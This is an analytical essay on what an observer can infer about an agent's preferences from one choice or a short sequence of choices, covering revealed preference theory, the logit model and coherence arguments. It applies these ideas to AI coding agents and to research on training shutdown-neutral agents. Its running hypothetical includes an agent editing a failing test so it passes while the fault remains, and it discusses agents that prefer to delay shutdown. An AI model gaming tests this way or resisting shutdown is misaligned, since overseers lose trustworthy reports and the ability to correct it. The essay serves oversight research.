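# Inferring AI systems' preferences from single observed choices in sequential settings

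## What does it mean to infer a preference from a choice?

To infer a preference from a choice is to treat what an agent did as evidence of what it wants. If a shopper takes apples rather than pears at the same price, that is some evidence that the shopper prefers apples. In the twentieth century, economists built a formal theory on such inferences and used it to study how consumers respond to prices. Computer scientists later worked on a related problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a numerical description of an agent's goal from its observed behaviour. The agent may now be an AI system that writes code, runs tests and decides many times in a single job what to do next. Its actions are often the most plentiful evidence its overseers have of what it wants.

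### Menus, rankings and gaps

A menu is the set of options open to an agent at one moment of choice, and a choice is the agent's selection of one of those options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are subjective because they belong to a particular agent, and comparative because they rank one thing against another, whereas a word like "good" evaluates a thing on its own. An agent strictly prefers x to y if it ranks x above y, and is indifferent between them if it ranks them as exactly equal.

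Most formal work assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options the agent either strictly prefers one or is indifferent between them. Real agents can violate this assumption. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. She neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, which is called a preference gap.

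A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap from a tie. Suppose someone adds that one minor pyramid would survive. If she had been exactly indifferent, she should now prefer losing the other pyramids to losing the panda, because the improved option is better than an option that tied with losing the panda. If she has a gap, she can accept that a surviving pyramid is an improvement and still be unable to rank the two losses. Some gaps close once the agent learns more or thinks longer, and others stay open because the agent has no common basis for comparing the options. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) holds that people can tell a gap from a tie and argues that the AI agents of the time could not. Gaps matter to an observer because an agent that has one must usually still act.

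A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers where the agent is indifferent. Only the order of the numbers matters, so an agent that ranks a above b above c can have utilities of 3, 2 and 1 or, equally well, 300, 2 and 1. Since Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, theorists have used lotteries to measure how much more an agent prefers one option to another. They set the utility of a at 1 and that of c at 0, then look for the gamble between a and c that the agent finds exactly as good as having b for certain. If that gamble gives a 70 per cent chance of a, then b has utility 0.7, assuming the agent values a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes.

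In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) explains that an option's utility only indicates how high it stands in the agent's ranking, and warns against reading it as a special good that agents try to accumulate, as the word might suggest. If an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, no utility function can fully represent its preferences, because any two numbers are either unequal, which represents a preference, or equal, which represents indifference. A single function can at most assign x a higher number than y whenever the agent prefers x to y, so we can't infer from a higher number that the agent has a preference.

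### Samuelson's idea and the weak axiom

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without reference to utility. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, his main motive was probably that most economists thought utility was impossible to measure, which left their subject on weak empirical ground. Purchases, by contrast, can be observed. Samuelson's principle, as stated in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019), is that a consumer who buys x when she could have bought y reveals that she prefers x to y. More generally, a revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to an agent based on its choices.

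The idea would be of little use if an agent could reveal a preference for x over y today and for y over x tomorrow. Samuelson therefore added a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, an agent that chooses x from a menu that also contains y never chooses y and not x from any menu containing both.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give about the shortest possible example of inconsistent choices. An agent chooses a from the menu {a, b, c} but b from the menu {a, b}, although the only option removed is one it had not chosen. A ranking that fits the first choice must put a above b, and a ranking that fits the second must put b above a, so no strict ranking fits both. A preference is usually said to rationalise a set of choices if each chosen option was the best available under that preference, so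 no strict preference rationalises this pair.

The converse also holds if the observer knows which single option the agent would pick from every possible menu of options in a finite set. If those picks satisfy the weak axiom, some ranking rationalises all of them. Observers rarely have such a complete record, and later economists studied incomplete ones. Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom in 1950 to exclude longer cycles, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found the condition that a finite list of purchases must meet for some utility function to rationalise it.

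Violations also matter when choices come one after another. Consider an agent that picks a when offered {a, b, c} all at once, but b from {a, b}. If it is offered c first and declines, it then chooses between a and b and takes b, even though the same three options were on offer. Rubinstein and Salant observe that the order of the choices becomes crucial to any description of such an agent's behaviour.

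An agent can violate the axiom without being confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor to a friend's house who can stay for tea or go home, and stays. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves in a hurry. The visitor chose tea over going home from the smaller menu but went home when the menu also included cocaine, which violates the axiom. Yet the visitor's tastes may not have changed, because the offer of cocaine changed what staying for tea would involve. The observer can restore consistency by redescribing the options, so that tea with a friend who has cocaine in the house counts as a different option from tea. But if any change of menu is allowed to turn old options into new ones, no record of choices could violate the axiom, and satisfying it would show nothing about the agent. The observer therefore has to decide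 which differences between options count, and can't do so from the choices alone.

### Two meanings of "preference"

Even if an agent's choices are perfectly consistent, it is still unclear what an observer has learned from them, because "preference" has two uses, which Rubinstein and Salant call behavioural and mental. A behavioural preference is a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, while a mental preference is a state of the agent that helps cause its choices.

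Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, defends the behavioural use in economics. By her definition, an economist who says that an agent prefers a to b means only that the agent does or would choose a over b from some specified menu. Hausman defends the mental use and calls preferences total subjective comparative evaluations. They are total because they take in everything that bears on the choice except the agent's beliefs and constraints, and subjective because they rank the options as the agent understands them. On this view, a preference produces a choice only in combination with a belief, so an observer who knows nothing about the agent's beliefs cannot infer the preference from the choice. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, had already called the notion of revealed preference unclear and urged economists to abandon it.

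The dispute largely concerns a case that Hausman takes from Francesco Guala. Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but falsely believes that it is closed. They behave the same way but have opposite preferences, so preferences seem to be something other than behaviour. Thoma answers that the observer has misidentified Tony's options. She argues that an economist should model him as choosing among the options he believes he has, which do not include Vesuvio. She accepts that this brings a mental element into the description of the options, but holds that preference itself remains behavioural. Hausman replies that Vincent and Tony have then made different choices, although they are sitting in the same restaurant, and that nobody can see from their behaviour what either of them chose. This reply does not refute Thoma's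 definition, but it makes the definition much less appealing to someone who hoped to work from observed behaviour alone.

The sense of "preference" an observer needs depends on their purpose, and a behavioural preference is often enough for prediction. Beck, a critic of the behavioural view, describes the standard procedure, in which economists estimate a utility function from choices on the menus they have observed, then work out which option on a new menu has the highest utility. This does not require knowing what goes on inside the chooser, and it applies to a firm or a computer program as readily as to a person.

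A preference can explain a choice only if it is more than the choice itself. If a diner's preference for the vegetarian dish is just her choosing it, then saying she chose it because she preferred it only means that she chose it because she chose it. Treating the preference as a disposition to choose the dish is somewhat more informative, since a disposition covers other occasions, but this doesn't explain what the disposition is based on.

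Predicting a choice can also require knowing what caused earlier choices, when the new options are unlike the old ones. In Hausman's example, a forecaster knows that a voter chose candidate P over candidate Q in the last election, and wants to predict how the same person will choose between two new candidates, R and S. The earlier vote helps only to the extent that it is evidence of which policies and personalities the voter favours. An overseer trying to predict how an AI agent will act in a situation that no test has covered faces a similar problem.

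Philosophers also dispute whether a machine can have preferences in the mental sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some mentalists deny it because a machine may behave in a way that fits a ranking but has no states of mind for the ranking to describe. Hausman limits his own account to human beings, but grants that one may ascribe preferences to committees, animals or robots, as dispositions that depend on belief and have some other causal basis. Functionalists count any state as a preference if it plays the right part in producing behaviour, whatever it is made of. On that reading, saying that a coding agent prefers working software means that something in the system combines with its representation of the situation to steer it towards working software. That claim can be true or false without any verdict on whether the system is conscious.

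A claim about a preference can be true or false even when choices are the only evidence for it. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare this situation with archaeology, where the evidence is old pots and pans but the theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an observer who has only a record of an AI system's actions can still ask what produced them.

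### Choices in sequence

Unlike the shopper with the apples, who chooses once, a coding agent makes a series of choices, and each one affects which options it has later. Researchers describe such agents using the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by scoring what it does.

A state is the situation the agent is in at a given step, and an action is what it does there, which leads to a new state. A trajectory is an actual or possible sequence of states and actions, complete or partial. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so it also covers what the agent would do outside a given trajectory, including in states it never reaches.

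A reward function scores each step. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that researchers usually write as γ, reduces the weight of scores that come later. If the scores are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a score of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1 to the total. With γ near 0, almost nothing beyond the present step counts. The usual assumption is that the agent acts to maximize this total on average. Together, a reward function and a discount factor rank whole trajectories, even though the agent selects only actions.

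For example, a programmer asks an AI agent to finish a change to a piece of software, and one of the automatic tests fails. The agent can Report the failure and hand the job back, which ends the episode with outcome R, or it can Continue. If it continues, it reaches a second menu, where it can either repair the fault, so that the test passes because the software works (outcome P), or edit the test so that it passes while the fault remains (outcome E).

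The agent has three complete trajectories: Report, which ends in R; Continue and then repair, which ends in P; and Continue and then edit, which ends in E. A policy for this agent specifies the probability that it continues at the first menu and the probability that it repairs at the second. If we ignore ties and gaps, an agent could rank the three outcomes in six ways.

The observer knows both menus and where each action leads. The observer's log stops after the agent's first action, and its only entry is "Continue".

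## What does one choice show when nothing else is known?

"Continue" is hard to interpret partly because it leads to a second menu, so the log does not show how the job ended. In a simpler case with no second menu, a coding agent has written two versions of a program and must hand in one. Version A runs faster, and version B is easier for people to read. The observer and the agent both know that these are the only options and what each one involves. The agent hands in A.

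Before the choice, the agent might have strictly preferred A, strictly preferred B, been indifferent between them, or had a preference gap. If it never takes an option when it strictly prefers another on the menu, handing in A rules out a strict preference for B. The other three possibilities remain. An agent that cares most about speed would hand in A. An agent that ranks the two versions equally might also hand in A, as might one with a preference gap, which has no common basis for weighing speed against readability. Both have to hand in something, and A doesn't go against their preferences.

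A bigger menu lets the observer rule out more. If the agent takes A from a menu of five versions, it does not strictly prefer any of the other four to A. But each of those four might tie with A or be separated from it by a gap, and the choice shows nothing about how the agent ranks them against one another. The observer can infer much more by assuming that the agent has a strict ranking without ties or gaps. A choice between two options then reveals the full ranking, and a choice from five reduces the possible rankings from 120 to 24. Much of this inference depends on the assumption, though the observer may credit it to the choice.

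### Permissible, mandatory and chosen

An option is permissible if the agent's preferences allow it, which in this simple case means that the agent strictly prefers no other option on the menu to it. It is mandatory if the agent's preferences allow no other option. The observer sees only which option the agent chose. If the agent acts within its preferences, the observer can infer that this option was permissible. One choice can't show that the option was mandatory, which would mean that the agent preferred it to everything else on the menu.

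Suppose the agent also has a version A+, which is A made slightly faster, so the menu is now {A, A+, B}. The agent prefers A+ to A, but it has a gap between B and each of the fast versions. A is not permissible, because A+ is better. A+ and B are both permissible, and neither is mandatory. If the agent hands in B today, it may hand in A+ tomorrow when given the same menu, although its preferences have not changed.

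An observer who recorded a strict preference for B after the first day would have predicted B again. Recording indifference between A+ and B would fit both days, but it leads to a false prediction on another menu. Let B+ be a slightly more readable version of B, and offer the agent {A+, B, B+}. An agent that is indifferent between A+ and B, and prefers B+ to B, must also prefer B+ to A+, so B+ is mandatory. The agent with the gap may still hand in A+. No complete ranking correctly describes what this agent's preferences allow on both menus, whereas the incomplete ranking does. (When choices come in sequence, what an agent with gaps may do also depends on how it plans.)

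### Why one choice always passes the test of rationality

An observer can't use the weak axiom of revealed preference to check whether a single choice was rational, because the axiom only forbids certain combinations of choices. A single choice satisfies it even if the agent chose by tossing a coin.

Afriat's theorem gives the corresponding test for purchases. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using it and similar theorems to evaluate AI systems. The data are a list of purchases, each with the bundle of goods the agent bought and the prices at the time. One bundle is directly revealed preferred to another if the agent bought the first when it could have afforded the second. The generalized axiom of revealed preference requires that if a chain of these comparisons leads from bundle x to bundle y, then x cost at least as much as y when the agent bought y. The theorem states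 that a list of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some continuous, concave utility function, which increases with the amount of each good, makes every purchase the best the agent could afford.

Two purchases are enough for a violation. Suppose a shopper has £4 to spend on each trip. When pears cost £2 and apples £1, she buys two pears. When the prices are swapped, she buys two apples. Each time she could have bought the other bundle for £2 and spent the remaining £2 on more fruit, so no such utility function fits both purchases.

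A single purchase can only be compared with itself, and a bundle can't be cheaper than itself, so a violating chain always involves at least two distinct observations, as Andrews notes in a proof. One utility function that fits a single purchase sets the utility of any bundle equal to its cost at that day's prices. This function makes the shopper indifferent between all the bundles that use up her budget, so whichever one she bought was among the best she could afford. The theorem therefore guarantees that some utility function rationalises her purchase, but not that she preferred what she bought.

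Longer records make the test more demanding, and Andrews points out that researchers can easily generate many choice problems for an AI system. Even a perfect score doesn't identify the system's goal, because many utility functions can fit the same finite list of choices, and a system can pursue a terrible objective consistently. Failing the test can also be misleading. The agent that hands in B today and A+ tomorrow from the same menu violates the weak axiom if the observer assumes that each pick shows everything it would choose, even though it never took an option that it ranked below another.

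### Repetition and small improvements

An observer can often restart an AI system from the same state and offer it the same menu a hundred times, which is impossible with a person. If the system chooses A on some runs and B on others, and never acts against a strict preference, it has no strict preference between A and B.

A run of identical picks is harder to interpret. An agent that picks A nine times in ten will still pick it ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time, and the observer needs a run of 29 to bring that chance below 5 per cent. An agent may also settle ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the first option on the list. If A is listed first, the agent would then pick it every time without preferring it, and the observer would discover this only by changing the order.

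Repeating the choice is not enough to distinguish indifference from a gap, since an agent with either may vary its picks. A small improvement to one option can distinguish them, as it did with the pyramids and the panda. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, call the improved option a "sweetening". With the two programs, the agent has a gap if it varies between A and B, always takes A+ over A, and still varies between A+ and B.

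This reasoning assumes that indifference is transitive, and the test can show a gap but not indifference. If the improvement settles the choice, the agent may have been indifferent, or it may have had a gap that only a smaller improvement would have revealed. The observer can try ever smaller improvements, but can't try every one.

### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley and colleagues used these ideas to train agents with preferences meant to keep them from resisting shutdown. They proposed that an agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, so that it does its work well, but no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so that it has no reason to delay or hasten its shutdown.

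On one behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if and only if it would choose between them at random. An agent that picks X over Y 60 per cent of the time therefore has no preference between them.

The agents moved around small grids collecting coins of different values. In the main example, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button, which added another four. The most valuable coin it could reach was worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one. Agents trained with an ordinary reward function, which gave them the value of each coin they collected, learned to press the button nearly every time.

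The experimental reward function penalised repetition. The agent played the same grid many times in a row, and for each coin it received

(c/m) × λᵉ

where c is the value of the coin and m is the most that the agent could collect on a run of that length. The exponent e is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length, minus the number there would have been if the agent had divided its runs evenly. The researchers set λ at 0.9. Suppose an agent has made seven long runs and three short ones. An even division would be five of each, so another long run earns 0.9², or 0.81, of the basic reward, and a short run earns about 1.23 times the basic reward. Because the agent could not tell which run in the series it was on, it had no way to take turns between the two lengths. The best available policy was to choose the length at random and then collect the best coins possible for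 that length.

Thornley and colleagues measured the randomness with Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, entropy is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either and 0 if it always chooses the same one. After 131,072 training runs each, the ten agents with the experimental reward averaged 0.995, and the ten with the ordinary reward averaged 0.199. An agent that chose one length 97 per cent of the time would score about 0.19. The agents with the experimental reward collected 90 per cent of the coin value available for the lengths they chose, and the others collected 94 per cent.

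These agents illustrate how little a single trajectory can show. An ordinary agent presses the button and then collects the 3-point coin. A randomising agent does the same on about half its runs. On the researchers' definition, only the ordinary agent prefers long runs. But if an observer thinks the two types equally likely and then watches one run in which the agent presses the button and collects the coin, the odds that the agent is ordinary rise only to about two to one.

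Results from different grids together suggest that the randomising agents had a gap and were not merely indifferent. In one grid, agents reliably chose a long run with a 2-point coin over a long run with a 1-point coin, but chose at random between the better long run and a short run with a 1-point coin. In another, agents chose at random between a long run and a short run that each offered a 1-point coin. However, Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each grid, so no single agent showed the whole pattern, although the researchers expected that one would.

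In a follow-up study, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained each neural network on a range of grids and tested it on new ones. With the experimental reward, two training algorithms produced average entropies of 0.75 and 0.77, while agents trained with the ordinary reward scored 0. The team also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices. In a sample training question, a policy memo could score at most 7 if the model kept the default shutdown time and at most 10 if it asked for longer. On new questions of this kind, Qwen's average probability of choosing a longer run fell from 0.995 to 0.487 after training, and Llama's fell from 0.789 to 0.502. The researchers read these probabilities directly from the models rather than sampling answers. With such access, an observer can learn from one query what would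 otherwise take many repetitions.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports a test in which the models could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score whichever length occurred. After training, Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. If the training had only made the models' answers noisier, these figures should have moved towards 0.5, but Qwen's went well past it and Llama's moved further away. Llama's result is harder to interpret, because the model also became reluctant to change its shutdown time when doing so would have raised its score at every length. It may have learned to avoid changing its shutdown time altogether.

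Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents sacrifice a lot of performance. A perfectly neutral agent keeps randomising between a short run and a long one however many more coins the long one offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness, which compares an agent only with others on runs of the same length, differs from the ordinary notion. Thorstad's objection also shows how extreme the intended gap is. A person who can't rank two options would presumably be able to choose if one of them improved enough, but this agent would keep randomising however much the long run improved.

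### How far one choice should change an observer's mind

So far, the agent has never chosen an option when it preferred another one. If agents sometimes err, or if hidden factors affect their choices, one pick no longer strictly rules out anything. It can still make some preferences more likely than others. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, use a common model of such choices, the logit model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. With two options, this gives

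P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

where d is the utility of A minus the utility of B. If d is 0, the agent picks A half the time. If d is 2, it picks A about 88 per cent of the time.

Suppose the observer considers only these two possibilities and thinks them equally likely. The agent picks A. By Bayes's rule, the probability that d is 2 becomes

0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50) ≈ 0.64

The probability that the agent prefers A by a utility difference of 2 rises to 0.76 after a second A and 0.85 after a third. It passes 0.95 after six in a row. If the fourth choice is B, the probability drops from 0.85 to 0.57, because an agent with that preference would rarely choose B.

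The first pick could not have raised the probability of a preference for A much further, even if the hypothesized preference had been far stronger. An agent certain to pick A is only twice as likely to pick it as an agent choosing at random between two options, so the probability could rise from one half to at most two thirds. With five options, the maximum would be five sixths.

Suppose the observer also considers that the agent might prefer B just as strongly (d = −2), and gives each of the three hypotheses a probability of one third. After one pick of A, the probability that the agent prefers A rises to 0.59 and the probability that it prefers B falls to 0.08. The probability that it has no preference is still exactly one third. So one choice can be evidence about the direction of a preference without making it any more likely that the agent has one. Three identical picks would reduce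 the probability of no preference to about 0.15.

The logit model assigns one number to each option, so it cannot represent a gap. It also complicates the small-improvement test. If A and B tie and an improvement adds 0.1 to the utility of A, the model predicts that the agent will pick the improved option, A+, over B 52.5 per cent of the time. An observer would need more than 1,500 trials to distinguish that from an even split with any confidence. A larger improvement works better. If the agent picks A+ over A 88 per cent of the time, but splits its picks evenly between A and B and also between A+ and B, then no assignment of one number to each option will fit.

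An agent that picks A 88 per cent of the time has a fairly strong preference for A under the logit model, but no preference under the definition used by Thornley and colleagues. The agent's choices can't show which account is right, because the accounts differ on whether the variation is error or part of what the agent's preferences allow.

How much a choice reveals also depends on the other options. In a worked example, Jern and colleagues suppose that each kind of candy has a utility of either 1 or 2, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the expected utility of candy X is 1.40 before any choice. The estimate rises to 1.56 if someone takes X when the alternatives are A and B, and to 1.51 if A is the only alternative. It rises to 1.45 if they take a bag with both X and A over a bag with only B, since they may have wanted A or simply more candy. If X is in every bag, the estimate stays at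 1.40.

Repeated choices don't reveal a preference if there was no alternative. *The Child as Econometrician* applies the same kind of model to experiments in which children watched a toy squirrel pick five objects of the same kind, such as red circles. The picks were evidence that Squirrel preferred red circles if the pool it picked from also contained blue flowers. If the pool contained only red circles, Squirrel would have picked them regardless of its preferences, so the children learned nothing about what it liked.

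Jern and colleagues tested whether people judge choices in this way. They gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, X. For about half the students the items were candies. For the rest they were electric shocks, and the question was how well the chooser tolerated X. The students who saw candies ranked choosing X alone over four other single candies as the strongest evidence of liking X. Their average ranking closely matched the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.98. For shocks, the correlation was 0.90 when the model estimated the utility of X itself and 0.93 when it estimated the chance that X had the highest utility. The students who saw shocks also agreed less with one another than those who saw candies.

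Simpler rules did worse than the full model. Ranking the candy choices by how likely they would be if the chooser liked X best gave a correlation of −0.51, because this ignores other reasons for making the same choice. Ranking them by how surprising they were gave 0.74. The students departed from the full model in one respect. They rated choices from a single-option menu as weaker evidence than choices in which every option contained X, although the model treats both as uninformative. In a later experiment, Jern and colleagues found that people don't expect others to maximise utility perfectly, which fits the model's assumption that choices are partly random. Since the choosers were imaginary, these experiments show how people draw inferences from a choice, but not how often those inferences are correct.

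## How do the things an agent chooses differ from the things it prefers?

The choosers in the candy experiments could pick what they wanted, but most agents choose one thing in order to get another. The statistician Leonard Savage based his decision theory on this difference in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and illustrated it with an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. If she breaks it into the bowl, she gets a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. If she uses the saucer, she gets a six-egg omelette or a five-egg one, and has a saucer to wash either way. If she throws the egg away, she gets a five-egg omelette, and has wasted an egg if it was good.

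Savage called the things the cook can do "acts" and the things that may happen to her "consequences". An act assigns a consequence to each way the world might be. If she reaches for the saucer, her choice is evidence about how she ranks omelettes, waste and washing up, and how likely she thinks it is that the egg is rotten, rather than about whether she likes saucers.

The domain of choice is the kind of thing an agent selects, and the domain of preference is the kind of thing it ranks. Savage began with preferences between acts and derived the ranking of consequences from imaginary acts that would have the same consequence however the world turned out. Some of these acts are impossible. For example, if the sixth egg is rotten, nothing the cook does can lead to a five-egg omelette and a wasted good egg. So even in the classic theory, the ranking of consequences depends partly on choices that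 no one could observe.

In sequential settings, an agent can choose between more kinds of things, and it can also have preferences over more kinds of things. A coding agent selects one action at a time, but it may do so by selecting a plan, which specifies what to do at every later choice point it might reach, or by following a policy. It may rank final outcomes, such as working software. It may rank trajectories, for instance if it objects to deleting a user's files even when it restores them afterwards. It may also rank lotteries, for instance by comparing a 90 per cent chance of a full repair with a guaranteed partial repair.

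An observer who records only what an agent does, and not why, soon makes bad predictions. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, imagine a rat that takes one route to collect a large cheese and a small blue one, and another to collect the large cheese and a small pink one. If the rat then wanted all three cheeses, an observer who averaged the two routes might predict that it would go straight to the large one. The rat would actually pass both small ones on the way, which the observer can work out only from what the rat wants.

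### What "Continue" rules out

The log of the coding agent in the running example stops at "Continue". Suppose that the agent has a strict ranking of the three outcomes, which are reporting the failure (R), repairing the fault (P) and editing the test (E). Suppose also that it knows where each action leads, keeps the same ranking throughout and plans ahead. At the second menu it will take whichever of P and E it ranks higher, so at the first menu it compares R with that option and continues unless R is its first choice. Uncertainty, changing preferences and other ways of planning all weaken the inference from "Continue" to the agent's ranking.

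Choosing "continue" therefore rules out two of the six possible rankings. One of the remaining four puts E first, R second and P last. An agent with that ranking would rather report the fault than repair it, and continues only because it intends to edit the test. The choice to continue therefore doesn't show that the agent prefers repairing the fault to reporting it.

| Log | Rankings that remain, best outcome first | What is settled | What is open |
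|---|---|---|---|
| Report | R P E, R E P | R is first | P against E |
| Continue | P R E, P E R, E P R, E R P | R is not first | Every pair |
| Continue, repair | P R E, P E R | P is first | R against E |
| Continue, edit | E P R, E R P | E is first | R against P |

If the observer initially thinks all six rankings are equally likely, seeing the agent choose "Continue" raises the probability that the agent prefers P to R from one half to three quarters. The probability that the agent prefers P to E stays at one half, although an overseer probably cares most about that comparison.

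If the next entry in the log is "Repair", the agent must rank P first. It might still edit the test whenever it found a fault too hard to repair, because the observer doesn't yet know whether it ranks R above E. The observer could find out by giving the agent a job in which repair is impossible and the agent knows it. The agent would then report the failure if it ranks R above E, or continue and edit the test if it ranks E above R.

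Knowing the agent's whole policy doesn't always help. Suppose the observer can also start the agent at the second menu. If the agent reports at the first menu and repairs at the second, its ranking must be R, P, E. If it continues at the first and repairs at the second, the observer learns no more than from the single log, because the agent never had to choose between R and E.

All of this assumes that the agent ranks outcomes, but it might just have a habit of continuing. Psychologists test for such habits in animals, as Abel and Ho describe, by training a rat to find water in a maze and then moving the water. If a rat with little training stops going to the old place, they take that as evidence that it was pursuing the water rather than repeating a movement. An observer could test the coding agent in a similar way by changing where "Continue" leads, telling the agent, and seeing whether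 it still chooses "Continue".

### Outcomes divided too finely

In this small tree, each outcome can be reached by only one route, so ranking the outcomes is equivalent to ranking the trajectories. Suppose the agent could also run the tests a second time before repairing the fault. Two trajectories would then end in P. An agent that ranks only outcomes would be indifferent between them, but one that ranks trajectories might strongly prefer one of them. The observer could also divide the outcomes more finely, treating two repairs as different outcomes because they happened at different times or left different lines in the log.

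Any behaviour at all maximises the expectation of some utility function, as Shah (2018) argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Shah was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had argued that highly optimised agents will appear coherent, meaning that people will not be able to predict any choice of theirs that breaks the axioms of expected utility. For any agent, one such utility function assigns 1 to every complete history in which the agent always followed its policy and 0 to every other history. The agent then gets the maximum by doing whatever it was going to do anyway, so even a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the research group AI Impacts makes the same point about a single record of behaviour. Whatever an agent did, it could have a utility function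 that ranks that history above all others.

A choice rules out some utility functions, such as those that rank another available history higher. But any record of choices is consistent with maximising some utility function, and past choices alone put no limit on what the agent will do next. Suppose an agent has repaired the fault in all 50 of its jobs so far. One utility function ranks histories with 51 repairs highest, while another favours histories with 50 repairs followed by an edited test. Both fit the record. An observer who expects another repair is also assuming that the 51st job offers the same outcomes as the first 50 in every respect the agent cares about.

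In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) asks whether a coarser domain would avoid the problem. His test case is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. These choices are consistent if the traveller ranks whole histories, since some people enjoy a round trip. But if the traveller ranks only states of the world at a moment, no consistent ranking of the three cities explains why it paid $150 to end up where it started.

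Ranking momentary states, though, excludes some goals that people have. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years. There may be no year in which a snapshot of the world contains enough information to show whether she has succeeded. He credits Shah with another example, a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

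The traveller's choices may not be inconsistent over the coarser domain either. Nobody returns to exactly the same state, since the traveller is now older, remembers the trip, and may be sunburnt. If those differences count, San Francisco after the journey is a different outcome from San Francisco before it, and the inconsistency disappears. Ngo later wrote in a note that he no longer thought his two definitions of coherence were necessarily useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

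*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply from AI Impacts, accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour but argues that it can still make some behaviours more likely than others. That seems right. An observer can reasonably think an agent is more likely to prefer working software than one exact sequence of 50 repairs and an edit, particularly if the developers trained it by scoring finished software. But that judgement rests on what the observer knew or assumed before reading the log.

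### Which differences may count?

The visitor who stayed for tea, but left when the friend also offered cocaine, raised the same difficulty on a small scale. *Internal Consistency of Choice*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1993), gives a more ordinary example. A dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket and takes nothing, but she would have taken an apple if there had been two. Like the visitor, she violates the weak axiom for an understandable reason. Sen concluded that judging whether choices are consistent requires knowing something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or the manners she follows.

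As with the tea, redescription restores consistency, this time by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when another is left" as different outcomes. But it is hard to say why this division is reasonable when dividing San Francisco by the traveller's sunburn seems like cheating. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that reasons should determine which divisions are allowed. He describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. When he can choose only between home and the mountains, however, he picks the mountains, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly.

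Maurice's preferences seem to be cyclic. He can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains and staying at home after turning down Rome are different outcomes. Broome allows him to distinguish them only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason for such a preference, Maurice has four outcomes and no cycle; otherwise he has three outcomes and is irrational.

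Broome's rule gives the axioms some content again, but it is better suited to deciding whether an agent is rational than to finding out what it wants. An observer can't apply it from behaviour alone. No menu could offer Maurice both ways of staying at home, so no choice could directly reveal which he prefers, and the observer has to judge his reasons instead. The rule also concerns what it is rational to care about, and training might leave an AI system caring about something that no rational person would, such as the order of the files in a folder. An observer who followed the rule would treat outcomes that differ only in file order as the same, and would therefore describe that system wrongly.

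### One path through time

Even preferences that don't extend over arbitrary histories can be impossible to test from a single sequence of choices. In *Is intertemporal choice theory testable?*, Kubler (2004) studied a consumer who buys goods and saves money over successive periods. The usual tests of consumer theory assume that we can observe how the same person's choices change as prices and income change. But in a real market each date comes only once, and what someone buys today may depend on what they expect to be able to buy tomorrow.

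Kubler considers a widely used class of preferences named after the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus. Without uncertainty, the consumer's utility from date t onwards is

vₜ = W(cₜ, vₜ₊₁)

where cₜ is what she consumes at that date, vₜ₊₁ is her utility from the next date onwards, and W is a function that increases in both. The function stays the same throughout her life, past consumption has no effect on it, and she never regrets an earlier plan. These look like strong restrictions. Kubler proves that, without uncertainty, they exclude almost nothing an observer could see. Even with a record of all her purchases, savings, prices and income, some function W makes the whole path optimal, given trivial conditions such as her staying within her budget.

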